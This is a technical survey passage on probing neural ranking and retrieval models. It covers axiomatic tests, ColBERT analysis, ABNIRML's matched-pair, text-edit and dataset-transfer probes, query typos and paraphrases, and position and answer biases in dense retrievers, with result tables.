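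The other reading is that the axioms, or the pairs built from them, describe good ranking poorly. The last column of the table gives this considerable support. In 82 per cent of the TP cases, the relevant page was the one with its query words further apart, so a ranker that obeyed the axiom would usually have disagreed with the judges. Some of the other figures in that column are based on too few cases to use (11 for M-TDC and 17 for TFC2). Most queries also had only one page marked relevant, so the other page in a pair may have been just as good.

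The LNC1 row looks like a fault in the pairs. Câmara and Hauff report using this axiom without adaptation, but they found 14.5 million cases, which is too many if the pages in each pair had to differ by a single added word, because web pages rarely do. Taken literally, the formula requires only that *some* non-query word occurs once more in d₂ than in d₁. Two unrelated pages with the same query-word counts will usually meet that condition in both directions. Any ranker then gets one direction right and the other wrong, so it scores 0.50 whichever page it ranks higher. This would explain why query likelihood also scored 0.50, although Fang and colleagues had shown that its formula satisfies LNC1.

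LNC2 is open to a different objection because Fang and colleagues set aside redundancy when they wrote it. Câmara and Hauff point out that someone could equally argue that a repeated page deserves no credit, since it adds nothing new. Without a threshold, the 0.00 also doesn't show whether DistilBERT scored the copies much lower or only slightly lower.

The second reading does not explain the TFC1 result. TFC1 agreed with the judges 91 per cent of the time, but DistilBERT's ranking matched it in only 61 per cent of pairs. Other features of the page must often have outweighed the term counts.

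### Rarity and exact matching in ColBERT

A ranker could give more weight to rare words without ordering every pair as an axiom requires. *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) looked for such tendencies in ColBERT. The model's score is a sum of one similarity per query token, so researchers can read each token's contribution directly. The study therefore partly examines the model's internals and is not a purely behavioural probe.

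To measure a word's importance, Formal and colleagues removed its contribution from the sum, reranked up to 1,000 candidates for each of 400 TREC queries, and correlated the new order with the old. A lower correlation means the word mattered more. Across words, this correlation fell as IDF rose (r = −0.4), so rarer words tended to matter more. IDF accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation, and part of the relationship may arise because BERT splits rare words into several tokens, each of which adds to the sum.

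Even a stopword could contribute to matching, because ColBERT's vectors depend on context. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the token "of" mostly matched the word "shingles" in documents, which BM25 cannot do.

Formal and colleagues also compared a query word's similarity scores when its closest match was the same word with its scores when the match was a different word. The difference was larger for rarer words (r = 0.667). In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", it was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". BERT already had this tendency before it was trained to rank, and the training strengthened it for the rarest words. Common words matched different words far more often. In "when did family feud come out", "come" matched words outside the query 97 per cent of the time, including "july" and "landing".

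*An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) found that ColBERT and a related ranker, COIL, give more weight to important words and exact matches.

These results may explain why DistilBERT ranks accurately but does poorly on the axioms, since a ranker can respond to rarity and exact matching by degrees and according to context. They don't establish that DistilBERT works this way. Formal and colleagues didn't test ColBERT on the axioms, and they chose it because it sums over query tokens much as BM25 does, whereas a cross-encoder has no such sum.

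### Matching on any measured property

MacAvaney and colleagues kept the idea of searching a collection for suitable pairs but no longer required an axiom. In their measure-and-match probes, the researcher picks one property to hold equal (the control) and another that differs (the variable). ABNIRML uses four properties:

- relevance, the grade that human judges gave the passage
- length, counted without stopwords
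- term frequency, which is higher in d₁ if at least one query word occurs more often there and none occurs less often
- overlap, the share of the passage's words that are query words

Each property can serve as variable or control, which gives twelve probes per collection. Varying term frequency while holding length equal corresponds to TFC1. The definition of term frequency is close to the relaxed definition used by Rennings and colleagues, but it excludes stopwords, so an extra "the" no longer counts as a difference. The pairs come from passages that people have judged.

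These are some of the effect scores on TREC DL 2019. A positive score means the ranker preferred the passage with more of the variable. VBERT is the plain BERT cross-encoder from earlier, and T5-large is a cross-encoder built on a larger language model.

| Variable | Held equal | BM25 | VBERT | T5-large | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Term frequency | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.53 | 31,619 |
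| Term frequency | Length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.53 | 19,770 |
| Term frequency | Relevance | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.42 | 303,058 |
| Length | Overlap | +0.51 | +0.20 | +0.18 | 3,963 |

BM25 again provides a check on the pairs. When the passages were equal in length, it ranked the one with more query words higher almost every time, as its formula requires. BM25 scored only 73 per cent on the looser pairs used by Rennings and colleagues. When term frequency was equal, BM25 could tell the passages apart only by length, which did not help identify the more relevant one.

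T5-large's result of +0.53 means that it scored the more relevant passage clearly higher in at least 53 per cent of pairs, even though the query words occurred equally often in both. It must therefore respond to something besides term frequency that human judges also respond to, as the first reading of Câmara and Hauff's results would predict. The probe does not identify what that is, because "relevance" here covers everything the judges took into account. Training to rank documents isn't essential, since SBERT, which was trained to compare sentences instead, scored +0.25 on the same probe.

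T5-large also scored +0.53 for term frequency when the passages were equal in length, so it still responded to how often query words appeared. However, passages with more query words also tend to be more relevant, and T5-large could be responding to that. When the two passages had the same relevance grade, the score fell to +0.42. The judges used only four grades, so passages with the same grade may still differ in relevance, but this difference would need to have a large effect to produce +0.42.

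On the second collection, ANTIQUE, T5-large scored +0.46 for relevance when term frequency was held equal, similar to its score on TREC. Its score for term frequency when length was held equal dropped to +0.31, while BM25's stayed at +1.00. The strength of a neural ranker's preference for query words therefore depends on the collection, and a score from TREC alone should not be used to describe the ranker in general.

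DistilBERT's equivalent of +0.22 on TFC1 is lower than both of T5-large's results, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the ranker. Câmara and Hauff used long web pages, did not describe filtering out stopwords, and drew their pairs from pages that query likelihood had already ranked highly. Nearly all of those pages probably contained plenty of query words, so their order would have depended on other features.

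The last row of the table helps explain the LNC2 result. When two passages have the same overlap, the longer one contains more query words in proportion to its extra length, much as a repeated document does, but it is ordinary text. All the neural rankers in ABNIRML tended to favour the longer passage on TREC, with scores from +0.11 to +0.20, whereas DistilBERT had scored practically every repeated page below the original. This suggests that repetition, rather than length, lowered the scores of those pages, although a longer passage may also score higher because it adds information.

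### Using axioms to explain a failure

Neural retrievers beat BM25 on most collections, but not on Touché 2020, which has 49 questions such as "Should bottled water be banned?" and 382,545 arguments from debating websites. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) found that neural retrievers often returned very short, useless entries, including one whose entire text below the title was "Pass". For the dense retriever TAS-B, 52 per cent of the top ten results had at most 20 words and had not been judged relevant, compared with 0.8 per cent for BM25.

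Thakur and colleagues then tested LNC2 on repeated copies of documents from 250 query–document pairs. BM25 satisfied it in 99.6 per cent of cases. The neural retrievers ranged from 75.3 per cent for CITADEL+, which keeps several vectors per document, to 35.2 per cent for TAS-B, which compresses each document into a single fixed-size vector. Thakur and colleagues consider TAS-B's result an expected consequence of that compression.

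The six systems rank almost the same on LNC2 as on accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. After Thakur and colleagues removed the titles and the shortest arguments from the collection and had people judge 1,064 more results, the correlation fell to 0.37, with LNC2 now tested without titles. BM25 still led, with an nDCG of 0.785 against 0.718 for the best neural retriever. LNC2 therefore seems to explain the attraction to short entries better than it explains BM25's remaining lead, though six systems are too few for a firm conclusion.

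They also tested several axioms on pairs of real documents from each system's top 50 results, where relaxed conditions again caused problems. BM25 satisfied TFC1 in 61.6 per cent of pairs, and the neural retrievers did so in 59 to 61 per cent. BM25 satisfied LNC1 in only 37.8 per cent, less than any of the neural retrievers. BM25's formula satisfies both axioms for any word with a positive IDF, so these numbers reflect the pairs more than the rankers. The results for another axiom, TFC3, include 33.3, 50.0 and 88.9 per cent, which suggests that very few pairs qualified. The study did not include cross-encoders.

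### Newer axioms and newer rankers

Câmara and Hauff had called for different axioms, and Heinrich, Vogel and colleagues (2025) wrote some for argument search in *Axiomatic Re-Ranking for Argument Retrieval*. One prefers the document whose best-matching sentence is closest in meaning to the query, according to a neural model of sentence similarity. They tested it by reordering the top ten results of existing systems. On Touché 2020, this raised the query likelihood baseline's nDCG@5 from 0.740 to 0.813. The gain was larger than that from any of 38 older axioms but was not statistically significant. Several systems entered in the 2021 competition did improve significantly. These experiments test whether the axiom describes good results, a check that TP failed badly in Câmara and Hauff's data. Heinrich and colleagues did not examine whether neural rankers follow the new axiom.

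*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) starts from 10,000 query–document pairs and edits the documents to fit each classical axiom, in order to find the parts of a cross-encoder that compute something like BM25. Building pairs this way avoids the shortage of natural pairs that forced Rennings and colleagues to loosen their conditions.

For LLM rerankers, "axiom" can also mean a rule about whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, rather than about which properties of a text should matter. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tests whether language models that recommend films follow such rules, for example by preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C.

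*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) tests the hypothesis that LLM rerankers behave like BM25 with better handling of vocabulary. It gives every ranker the same set of documents so that differences in retrieval cannot affect the comparison. The LLM rerankers' orderings diverged from those of word-matching methods, and the models also differed from one another in how much redundancy they allowed. This divergence does not show whether LLM rerankers favour repeated query words, because T5-large's orderings would also diverge from BM25's, yet it scored +0.53 for term frequency. Testing for that preference would take matched pairs in which little else differs.

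## Building pairs by editing documents

Matched pairs cannot isolate every property. To test word order by matching, a researcher would need two real passages with the same words in a different order, and collections rarely contain them. In their text-manipulation probes, MacAvaney and colleagues therefore create the second passage by editing a judged one, then compare the ranker's scores for the two. A drawback is that some edited texts do not resemble anything a person would write.

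### Choosing an edit and a control

Suppose the question is whether one more mention of a query word raises a passage's score. The passage is "Cut tulips last five to seven days in a vase", and the obvious edit is to append "Many gardeners grow tulips". But this also makes the passage longer and takes it off the subject. A control edit of equal length deals with that, for example appending "Many gardeners grow carrots" to another copy. Here are some invented scores:

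| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Original passage | 6.0 |
| With "Many gardeners grow tulips" | 5.9 |
| With "Many gardeners grow carrots" | 5.2 |

The extra mention seems to have no effect when the edited document is compared with the original, but it adds 0.7 to the score when the comparison is with the control, which counts as a preference if δ is 0.4. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the second isolates the effect of the query word. The first is more useful to someone who wants to know whether padding a page in this way raises its score.

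Fayyaz and colleagues use a control of this kind to test repetition. They start with a sentence that answers a question such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" and add two sentences from the same article. In one version the added sentences name Maher, and in the other they don't. Both versions have the same number of sentences, though not necessarily the same number of words. The dense retrievers they tested tended to score the version with more mentions higher.

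Edits can also separate properties that usually occur together, such as containing the query words and answering the question. *RARE* (2025), a benchmark for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, either deletes the answer and leaves the other wording alone, or translates the document into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues instead replaced the answering sentence with another that named the same person or place. Most of the retrievers they tested scored the version with the answer higher, but the basic version of Contriever, trained without relevance labels, scored it lower.

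### Choosing the documents and the place

Many edits fit only some documents. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), a study of language models that judge how similar two texts are, replaces a name in a document's middle sentence. If that sentence has no suitable name, the program searches up to five sentences on either side. ABNIRML has 7,290 pairs for its sentence-shuffling probe and 9,260 for its word-shuffling probe, presumably because a one-sentence passage has no sentences to reorder. When comparing two edits, it's worth using only the passages that can take both.

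The edit needs to be in the same place in the test and control copies. Fayyaz and colleagues moved the sentence containing the answer within a document and changed nothing else. All six of their main retrievers gave lower scores on average when that sentence was no longer first. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) varies both place and size, inserting filler text at the beginning, middle or end of a document, in amounts from 5 to 100 per cent of its original length. If a ranker reads only the first 512 tokens, an edit further down will not change its score, whether or not the ranker responds to the property being tested.

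Placing edits at random can also hide an effect. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, who deleted single words from documents and rescored them with a BERT ranker. The score depended on only a few words per document, often ones that also appeared in the query. A typo in a randomly chosen word will usually miss these words, so its average effect may be close to zero even if a typo in one of them would greatly lower the document's score.

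Rescoring an edited document requires keeping everything except its text fixed. A dense retriever must encode the edited copy instead of reusing the original's embedding. BM25 should keep the inverse document frequencies and average document length of the original collection. If the edit is random, as shuffling is, scoring several shuffles of each passage will show how much the result depends on chance.

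### ABNIRML's eight edits

Classical search engines often remove stopwords and lemmatise words, reducing them to their dictionary forms ("lasted" becomes "last"). Neural rankers normally read unaltered text, so MacAvaney and colleagues tested both operations. They also shuffled text in three ways to test the effect of word order, and made a subtler change by adding typos from a list of common misspellings.

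The last two edits add text. For the first, MacAvaney and colleagues used DocT5Query to generate four queries that each passage might answer, and added these queries to the passage. For the second, they added one irrelevant sentence to the end of the passage as a contrast.

These are the effect scores on TREC DL 2019. A positive score means the ranker scored the edited text higher. SBERT is the model trained to compare sentences rather than to rank.

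| Edit | BM25 | SBERT | VBERT | T5-large | ColBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove stopwords and punctuation | +0.00 | −0.23 | +0.18 | −0.80 | −0.68 |
| Lemmatise | +0.00 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| Shuffle words | +0.00 | −0.06 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Shuffle sentences | −0.00 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Shuffle prepositions | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
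| Add typos | −0.23 | +0.07 | −0.09 | −0.27 | −0.42 |
| Add predicted queries | +0.34 | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 |

T5-large scored the shuffled passage clearly lower in at least 76 per cent of pairs, while SBERT hardly reacted on average. MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that training for ranking produces the sensitivity to such drastic edits, since SBERT is also a pretrained language model. It is a reasonable guess, but SBERT differs from the rankers in other ways. It has a smaller, multilingual base model, and its training data included duplicate questions, which reward a model for ignoring differences in wording. Testing one base model before and after ranking training would be cleaner. (Whether a ranker needs word order to rank well is a separate matter.)

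MacAvaney and colleagues also report that word-matching methods cope with typos better than the trained neural rankers, with one exception, the dense retriever ANCE on TREC. Their figures show that VBERT is also an exception on TREC, where its −0.09 is milder than BM25's −0.23. On ANTIQUE the claim holds for all the trained neural rankers, which range from −0.36 to −0.56, compared with −0.32 for BM25.

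### Narrowing an interpretation with smaller edits

Shuffling the words in each sentence destroys phrases, grammar and much of the meaning, so the −0.76 alone doesn't identify what T5-large responded to. Shuffling whole sentences keeps all of these and changes only the order of the passage's points, and T5-large's score for this was −0.14. Most of its reaction to shuffled words must therefore come from order within sentences. The smaller effect of shuffling sentences could reflect how coherent the passage is or a preference for answers near the start, and MacAvaney and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Dividing −0.14 by −0.76 doesn't show that sentence order accounts for 18 per cent of the effect, because effect scores count preferences and don't add up.

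Shuffling only the prepositions is a narrower edit than shuffling all the words. It can turn "from Paris to London" into "to Paris from London". T5-large scored −0.31 and VBERT −0.01, so the two rankers seem to differ in how much they use prepositions.

The shuffling edits must have changed something besides word order, because two methods that ignore order still had nonzero scores. Word Mover's Distance, the older method that compares word vectors, scored −0.21 on TREC for both shuffled prepositions and shuffled words, and BM25 scored +0.05 on ANTIQUE for shuffled prepositions. Perhaps the program split each passage into words and punctuation marks and rejoined them with different spacing. Some of T5-large's −0.31 may have the same cause. The right control would be a copy that the program splits and rejoins without moving anything.

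Two studies outside ranking suggest a finer series of edits. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) cuts a text into blocks of eight, four, two or one words and shuffles the blocks. With T5, the similarity between the internal representations of the original and shuffled texts fell from 0.906 for blocks of eight to 0.729 for single words. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) places each block size n on a scale from word shuffling (0) to sentence shuffling (1). Applied to effect scores, this would be

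$$\text{GR}(n)=\frac{s_n-s_{\text{word}}}{s_{\text{sentence}}-s_{\text{word}}}$$

If T5-large scored −0.45 for shuffled blocks of four words (an invented figure), GR(4) would be 0.31/0.62, or 0.5. Keeping runs of four words together would then recover half the gap, which would suggest that the ranker responds to short phrases. A value near 0 would suggest that it responds to longer stretches of text.

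### Adding relevant and irrelevant text

The strangest results in ABNIRML's table, in its last two rows, come from adding text to a passage. Adding predicted queries, which should make the passage more obviously relevant, lowered its score with all the trained neural rankers on TREC, while adding an irrelevant sentence usually raised it. MacAvaney and colleagues warn that websites could exploit this by padding their pages.

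But the two additions differ in form as well as relevance. One is a string of four questions and the other is an ordinary sentence, so the form of the predicted queries, rather than their content, may be lowering the score. Appending four queries generated for a different passage would test this. If they lowered the score just as much, relevance would explain little of the drop.

It is also unclear how irrelevant the added sentences were. Adding a sentence can raise a document's BM25 score only if the sentence contains a query word, unless a query word is so common that its IDF is negative. BM25's result for this edit on ANTIQUE was +0.25, so at least a quarter of the added sentences probably contained a query word. The result of −0.03 on TREC suggests that fewer did, but rises and falls in score could be cancelling out.

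Later studies found that extra text can lower a document's ranking. Usuha, Kato and Fujita (2024), in *Over-penalization for Extra Information in Neural IR Models*, report that adding a sentence can lower the ranking unreasonably far, especially if the sentence resembles others in the document. Fayyaz and colleagues describe the added sentence in that study as relevant, and they found a similar effect with irrelevant text. The dense retrievers they tested scored a single sentence that answered the query higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article, excluding any further mention of the person or thing in the query.

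These results are hard to reconcile with ANCE's +0.39 for an added irrelevant sentence. The tests differ in the amount of text, one sentence versus most of an article, and in the starting documents. Every document in that test by Fayyaz and colleagues contained the answer. MacAvaney and colleagues write of adding sentences to relevant passages, but their 9,260 pairs match the total number of judged passages for the 43 queries, and assessors had marked only 26 per cent of those as relevant or highly relevant. An extra sentence can dilute a good answer but does little harm to a passage that was already useless. Splitting ABNIRML's existing results by relevance grade would test this explanation without any new edits.

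Length alone seems an unlikely cause of the increase. MacAvaney and colleagues point to their matched pairs, in which longer passages of equal relevance gained almost nothing (+0.00 for T5-large on TREC). *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) comes closer to a control edit by lengthening the texts in a collection, either by repeating them or by joining different texts together, and then measuring how much search results change. Joining different texts harmed the results of the embedding models it tested, but repetition mostly didn't. Because all the texts were lengthened, this doesn't show how one repeated document would rank against documents of normal length. In the LNC2 test by Thakur and colleagues, TAS-B often gave such documents lower scores.

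Usuha and colleagues reduced the penalty by scoring a document in segments and combining the segment scores. They prove that the penalty disappears when each segment is a single sentence. If the document's score is its highest segment score, for instance, adding a sentence can't lower it, because the other segments keep their scores. But segments this short separate a sentence like "They last a week" from the earlier sentence that explains what "they" are.

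### Editing the query

A document edit leaves the competing documents alone, so a fall in the edited document's score can cost it places. A query edit changes the score of every document at once. Suppose a ranker scores three passages for "how long do tulips last in a vase" and for two misspelled versions (again with invented scores):

| Passage | Original query | "tulpis" | "vsae" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
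| A | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Passage A loses four points both times, but only the second misspelling changes the order, so the useful comparison is between whole rankings. A rank correlation measures how much the order changed, while a measure such as nDCG indicates whether the results got worse. A full description needs both, since a ranker can swap many equally relevant documents without changing nDCG.

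The ideal response is also clearer for pairs of queries than for pairs of documents. If two queries express the same need, a good ranker should return equally good results for both, but it may reasonably prefer one version of a document to another. The difficulty is making sure that the two queries express the same need.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) sorted pairs of queries that people had written for the same task, and found that 57 per cent of the differences left the meaning unchanged. They then wrote ten programs to imitate such changes and inspected most of the output by hand. Replacing a word with its first synonym in the WordNet dictionary gave a valid query less than 38 per cent of the time, and turned "what is a active margin" into "what is a active border". They accepted all swaps of two words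 without inspection, which is a little lenient, since swapping the cities in "flights from Paris to London" changes which flight is requested.

With the valid queries alone, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent on average across seven ranking methods. Much of that drop came from the first stage, where BM25 used the altered query to find candidates. When only the reranker received the altered query, accuracy fell by 9 per cent on average. Tests meant to describe the reranker should therefore keep the candidates fixed.

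Typos reduced ranking quality the most. On TREC 2019, the nDCG of a T5 cross-encoder fell from 0.700 to between 0.396 and 0.495, depending on the kind of typo, and BM25's fell from 0.480 to between 0.231 and 0.275. Removing stopwords from the query lowered the T5 ranker's nDCG only slightly, to 0.687, although ABNIRML's T5 rankers strongly preferred documents with their stopwords intact. The two results are compatible because the document probe compares a stripped passage with its intact original, while stripping the query leaves all the passages intact.

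Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) also found that typos in queries harmed BERT rerankers and dense retrievers, and they made both more robust by including typos in training. Typos harm some newer models much more than others. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled one word in each MS MARCO query. Accuracy fell by about 42 per cent for Contriever and 17 per cent for BGE-M3, another BERT-style retriever, but by only 6 to 12 per cent for three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, also built on large language models but specialised for queries that need reasoning, lost about 27 per cent. A large base model therefore does not by itself protect a retriever from typos.

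Replacing a word with a synonym harmed every model, with losses of 22 to 27 per cent on MS MARCO. Poor edits may have caused some of this loss. Li and colleagues used the same two replacement methods that Penha and colleagues had found unreliable, and one of their examples changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

The same edit also has a larger effect on a short query. Rewording whole queries lowered retrieval effectiveness by 13 to 20 per cent on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but by about 3 per cent on HotpotQA, where they average 17.6. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer query has enough other words to compensate. Comparisons between collections should therefore report both the type of edit and how much of each query it changed.

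Editing a query can even improve retrieval. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reports that inserting one or two unrelated words raised the accuracy of GTE-Qwen2, a retriever built on a large language model, from 23.3 to 24.3, and suggests that some edits accidentally add useful search terms. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording prompts to language models, comes with a similar warning that free paraphrasing can improve accuracy as well as test sensitivity to wording. Gains and losses can cancel out in an average over queries, just as opposing preferences can in an effect score, so it is best to report them separately.

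## Testing meaning, style and facts with data made for other purposes

A program can delete stopwords or misspell a word, but it can't reliably make clumsy English sound natural. Fluency, the degree to which a text reads as though a native speaker wrote it, also has no simple measure, so a researcher can't search a collection for two passages that differ only in fluency. Formality has the same problems. A program would need the right answer before it could measure or change a passage's factual correctness.

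Datasets made for other purposes often contain suitable pairs of texts. JFLEG, a dataset for grammar correction, contains sentences from English fluency tests, each with corrections by four fluent speakers. In their dataset-transfer probes, MacAvaney and colleagues treat the original sentence and a correction as two documents and compare a ranker's scores for them. Reusing human corrections avoids the expense of commissioning new ones, but the researcher can't control what else changes. Someone correcting a sentence may also shorten it or replace a word that affects the ranker's score.

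### Finding a query for a pair that has none

Grammar correction doesn't involve a search query, so the researcher has to supply one. For several probes, MacAvaney and colleagues pick a random noun phrase that occurs in both texts and discard pairs that share none. For the invented pair "The council approved the new tram line on Monday" and "On Monday the new tram line won the council's approval", the query could be "the new tram line".

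This assumes that the phrase resembles a query a person would type and that both texts are equally good results for it. The first assumption is doubtful for rankers trained on MS MARCO, whose queries are questions with an average of 7.5 words. The second matters more, because if one text suits the query better, the probe measures relevance as well as style.

Some datasets have a more natural query. The formality pairs come from Yahoo Answers, so MacAvaney and colleagues used the question each text answered as the query. For news summaries, they used the article's headline. A headline is not a search query either, and its wording may be closer to the summary or to the article.

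### Paraphrases and style

The paraphrase probe is symmetric and has 3,421 pairs from a Microsoft collection. The share of pairs whose scores differed by more than δ was highest for SBERT, which had not been trained to rank, at 0.94. It was 0.91 for T5-base, 0.88 for T5-large, 0.82 for VBERT and 0.60 for BM25.

MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing can "drastically" change a score. The probe supports a weaker claim, because a difference just above δ might move a document by only one place. The probe also lacks a baseline of sentence pairs with different meanings. If 99 per cent of those pairs differed by more than δ, the 94 per cent figure would suggest that the ranker barely recognises paraphrases. But if δ is small for short texts with noun-phrase queries, almost any rewording would change the score by more than δ.

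The directional probes suggest which differences matter. In the table, a positive score means the ranker preferred the fluent text, the formal text or the summary. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Preferred text | BM25 | VBERT | EPIC | T5-large | ColBERT | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.07 | +0.24 | 5,073 |
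| Fluent, spelling corrected | +0.01* | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.13 | +0.18 | 5,187 |
| Formal, on entertainment | +0.04 | +0.04* | +0.19 | +0.23 | +0.01* | 2,960 |
| Formal, on family matters | −0.08 | −0.12 | +0.13* | +0.08* | −0.14 | 3,761 |
| Summary, BBC | +0.66 | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.33 | 17,938 |
| Summary, CNN | +0.37 | +0.16 | −0.72 | −0.54 | −0.33 | 7,154 |
| Summary, Daily Mail | −0.01* | −0.26 | −0.93 | −0.58 | −0.71 | 18,930 |

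All four neural rankers favoured fluent text even after the spelling was corrected, so bad spelling alone can't explain the preference. The effect was modest, and much smaller than that of shuffling words on the same rankers.

Results for formality are less consistent. VBERT and ColBERT showed no significant preference between formal and informal answers about entertainment, but favoured informal answers about family matters. A combined score for both topics would hide this difference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites later work in which dense retrievers favoured formal writing, and studies how a preference for machine-written text changes during training.

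The summary probes show that a result can depend heavily on the borrowed data. T5-large slightly preferred BBC summaries to the full articles but strongly preferred CNN and Daily Mail articles to their summaries. BM25's score also fell from the BBC data to the CNN and Daily Mail data, and BM25 can respond only to headline words and length. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that BBC summaries repeat more of the headline. The BBC summaries are also shorter, usually one sentence instead of about three. A claim that T5-large "prefers detail" would therefore depend largely on the choice of news source.

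These scores also do not allow a clean comparison between rankers. VBERT and EPIC could not process a whole article at once, so MacAvaney and colleagues split it into passages and combined the results, which may raise or lower an article's score. The CNN result also ranged from −0.42 to +0.15 across their five trained copies of VBERT.

### Correct answers and expected answers

To test factual correctness, MacAvaney and colleagues used Natural Questions, a dataset of questions with known answers. They replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type and length. For the question "who makes the iphone", for example, "Apple" might become "Toyota". The question serves as the query, which removes one weakness of the style probes. They dropped questions that contained the answer, because replacing it would also remove a query word from the passage.

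On 13,831 pairs with an organisation as the answer, T5-large scored +0.38, so it clearly preferred the correct passage in at least 38 and at most 69 per cent of pairs. Word Mover's Distance scored +0.34 and VBERT only +0.07. VBERT's score is smaller than the standard deviation across its five trained copies, which averaged 0.095 over the dataset-transfer probes. T5-large's preference was weaker when the answer was a person (+0.14).

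MacAvaney and colleagues infer that T5 learned facts about the world and uses them in ranking. Word Mover's Distance got nearly the same score just by comparing word vectors, so T5's score alone isn't enough to show that it uses such facts.

A newer study makes the inference more specific by measuring which answer each model expects. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, turned facts from a collection called LAMA/TREx into short template sentences. One sentence gives the recorded answer and the other gives an alternative of the same type. Separately, they removed the answer from a prompt and used the model's word-prediction layer to compute

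$$x=\log p(\text{recorded answer})-\log p(\text{alternative})$$

A large x means that the model rates the recorded answer as very likely. For all eight dense retrievers, x predicted the difference between the two retrieval scores, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Even the strongest correlation leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Avigad and colleagues also compared passages that match the relation in the query but give an unexpected answer with passages that contain the expected answer but state a different relation. In an invented example, the query is "What is the capital of France?" and the two passages are "The capital of France is Lyon" and "The largest city in France is Paris". They would want the retriever to rank the first passage higher, because it at least addresses the question. The more strongly a model expected an answer,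 the more its scores tended to shift towards the passage containing it, although the correlations were lower (0.13 to 0.30).

In a further test on questions with several valid answers, the retrievers also favoured the answer that the model had learned best. This makes it harder to defend their preference on the grounds that the Lyon passage is false. For a question about treatments for an illness, they could rank the best-known treatment above equally valid ones, and for a fact that has changed since training, they could favour an outdated answer. They are therefore better described as preferring the answer the model predicts than as preferring the true one. The main tests used only cases in which the model already predicted the recorded answer, so they don't show how often this preference affects ordinary queries.

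### Documents assembled around a known fact

Fayyaz and colleagues borrowed sentences instead of finished pairs, which gave them more control. The sentences came from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which people have marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). The collection is usually used to train programs to extract facts from text. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation, so this triple becomes "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" and the answer is "University of Zurich".

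They kept only facts for which exactly one sentence in the article, the evidence sentence, contained both the subject and the answer. They then sorted the article's other sentences by whether they named the subject, and assembled documents from the pieces. Each test has 250 queries, with two documents per query:

| Test | Document 1 | Document 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer presence | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | Sentence naming the subject but not the answer, then neutral sentences |
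| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Exact names | Subject's name as in the query | Another form of the name |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence, then the neutral sentences |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two more that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two that don't |

Both documents contain the answer in every test except the first. The retrievers generally favoured Document 1. The two Dragon models, which were also the most accurate on Natural Questions, responded most strongly to the answer.

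The test of exact names pairs the query "When was Seyhun born?" with two documents, one that calls the architect "Seyhun" and another that calls him "Houshang Seyhoun". Exact matches scored higher, with a t-statistic of 14.37 for the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.62 for Dragon+. These figures come only from queries with short names. When Fayyaz and colleagues used the long name in both query and document, most retrievers gave higher scores than when both used the short name, although both were exact matches. A long name gives the retriever more words to match, so including long names would have mixed the effect of an exact match with the effect of matching more words.

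The position result may reflect the training data as much as dense retrievers in general. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tested models with the relevant text at ten different positions in the same document. Models fine-tuned on answers near the beginning gave their highest scores when the text was in the first position, while those fine-tuned on answers near the end scored it highest in the ninth. When the answers in the training data were spread evenly, scores varied much less with position.

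*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) groups 92,749 questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset made for reading comprehension, by where in the passage the answer begins. The passages remain natural because no text is moved. But each group contains different questions, so a fall in accuracy for late answers could be partly due to those questions being harder.

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, reused four of the tests, with 200 pairs each, to see whether rewriting the query helps. Before rewriting, the average size of t over six retrievers was 15.57 for brevity, 5.28 for position and 5.17 for repetition. Having a language model rewrite the query reduced the average over all four tests from 8.72 to 4.02, a 54 per cent drop.

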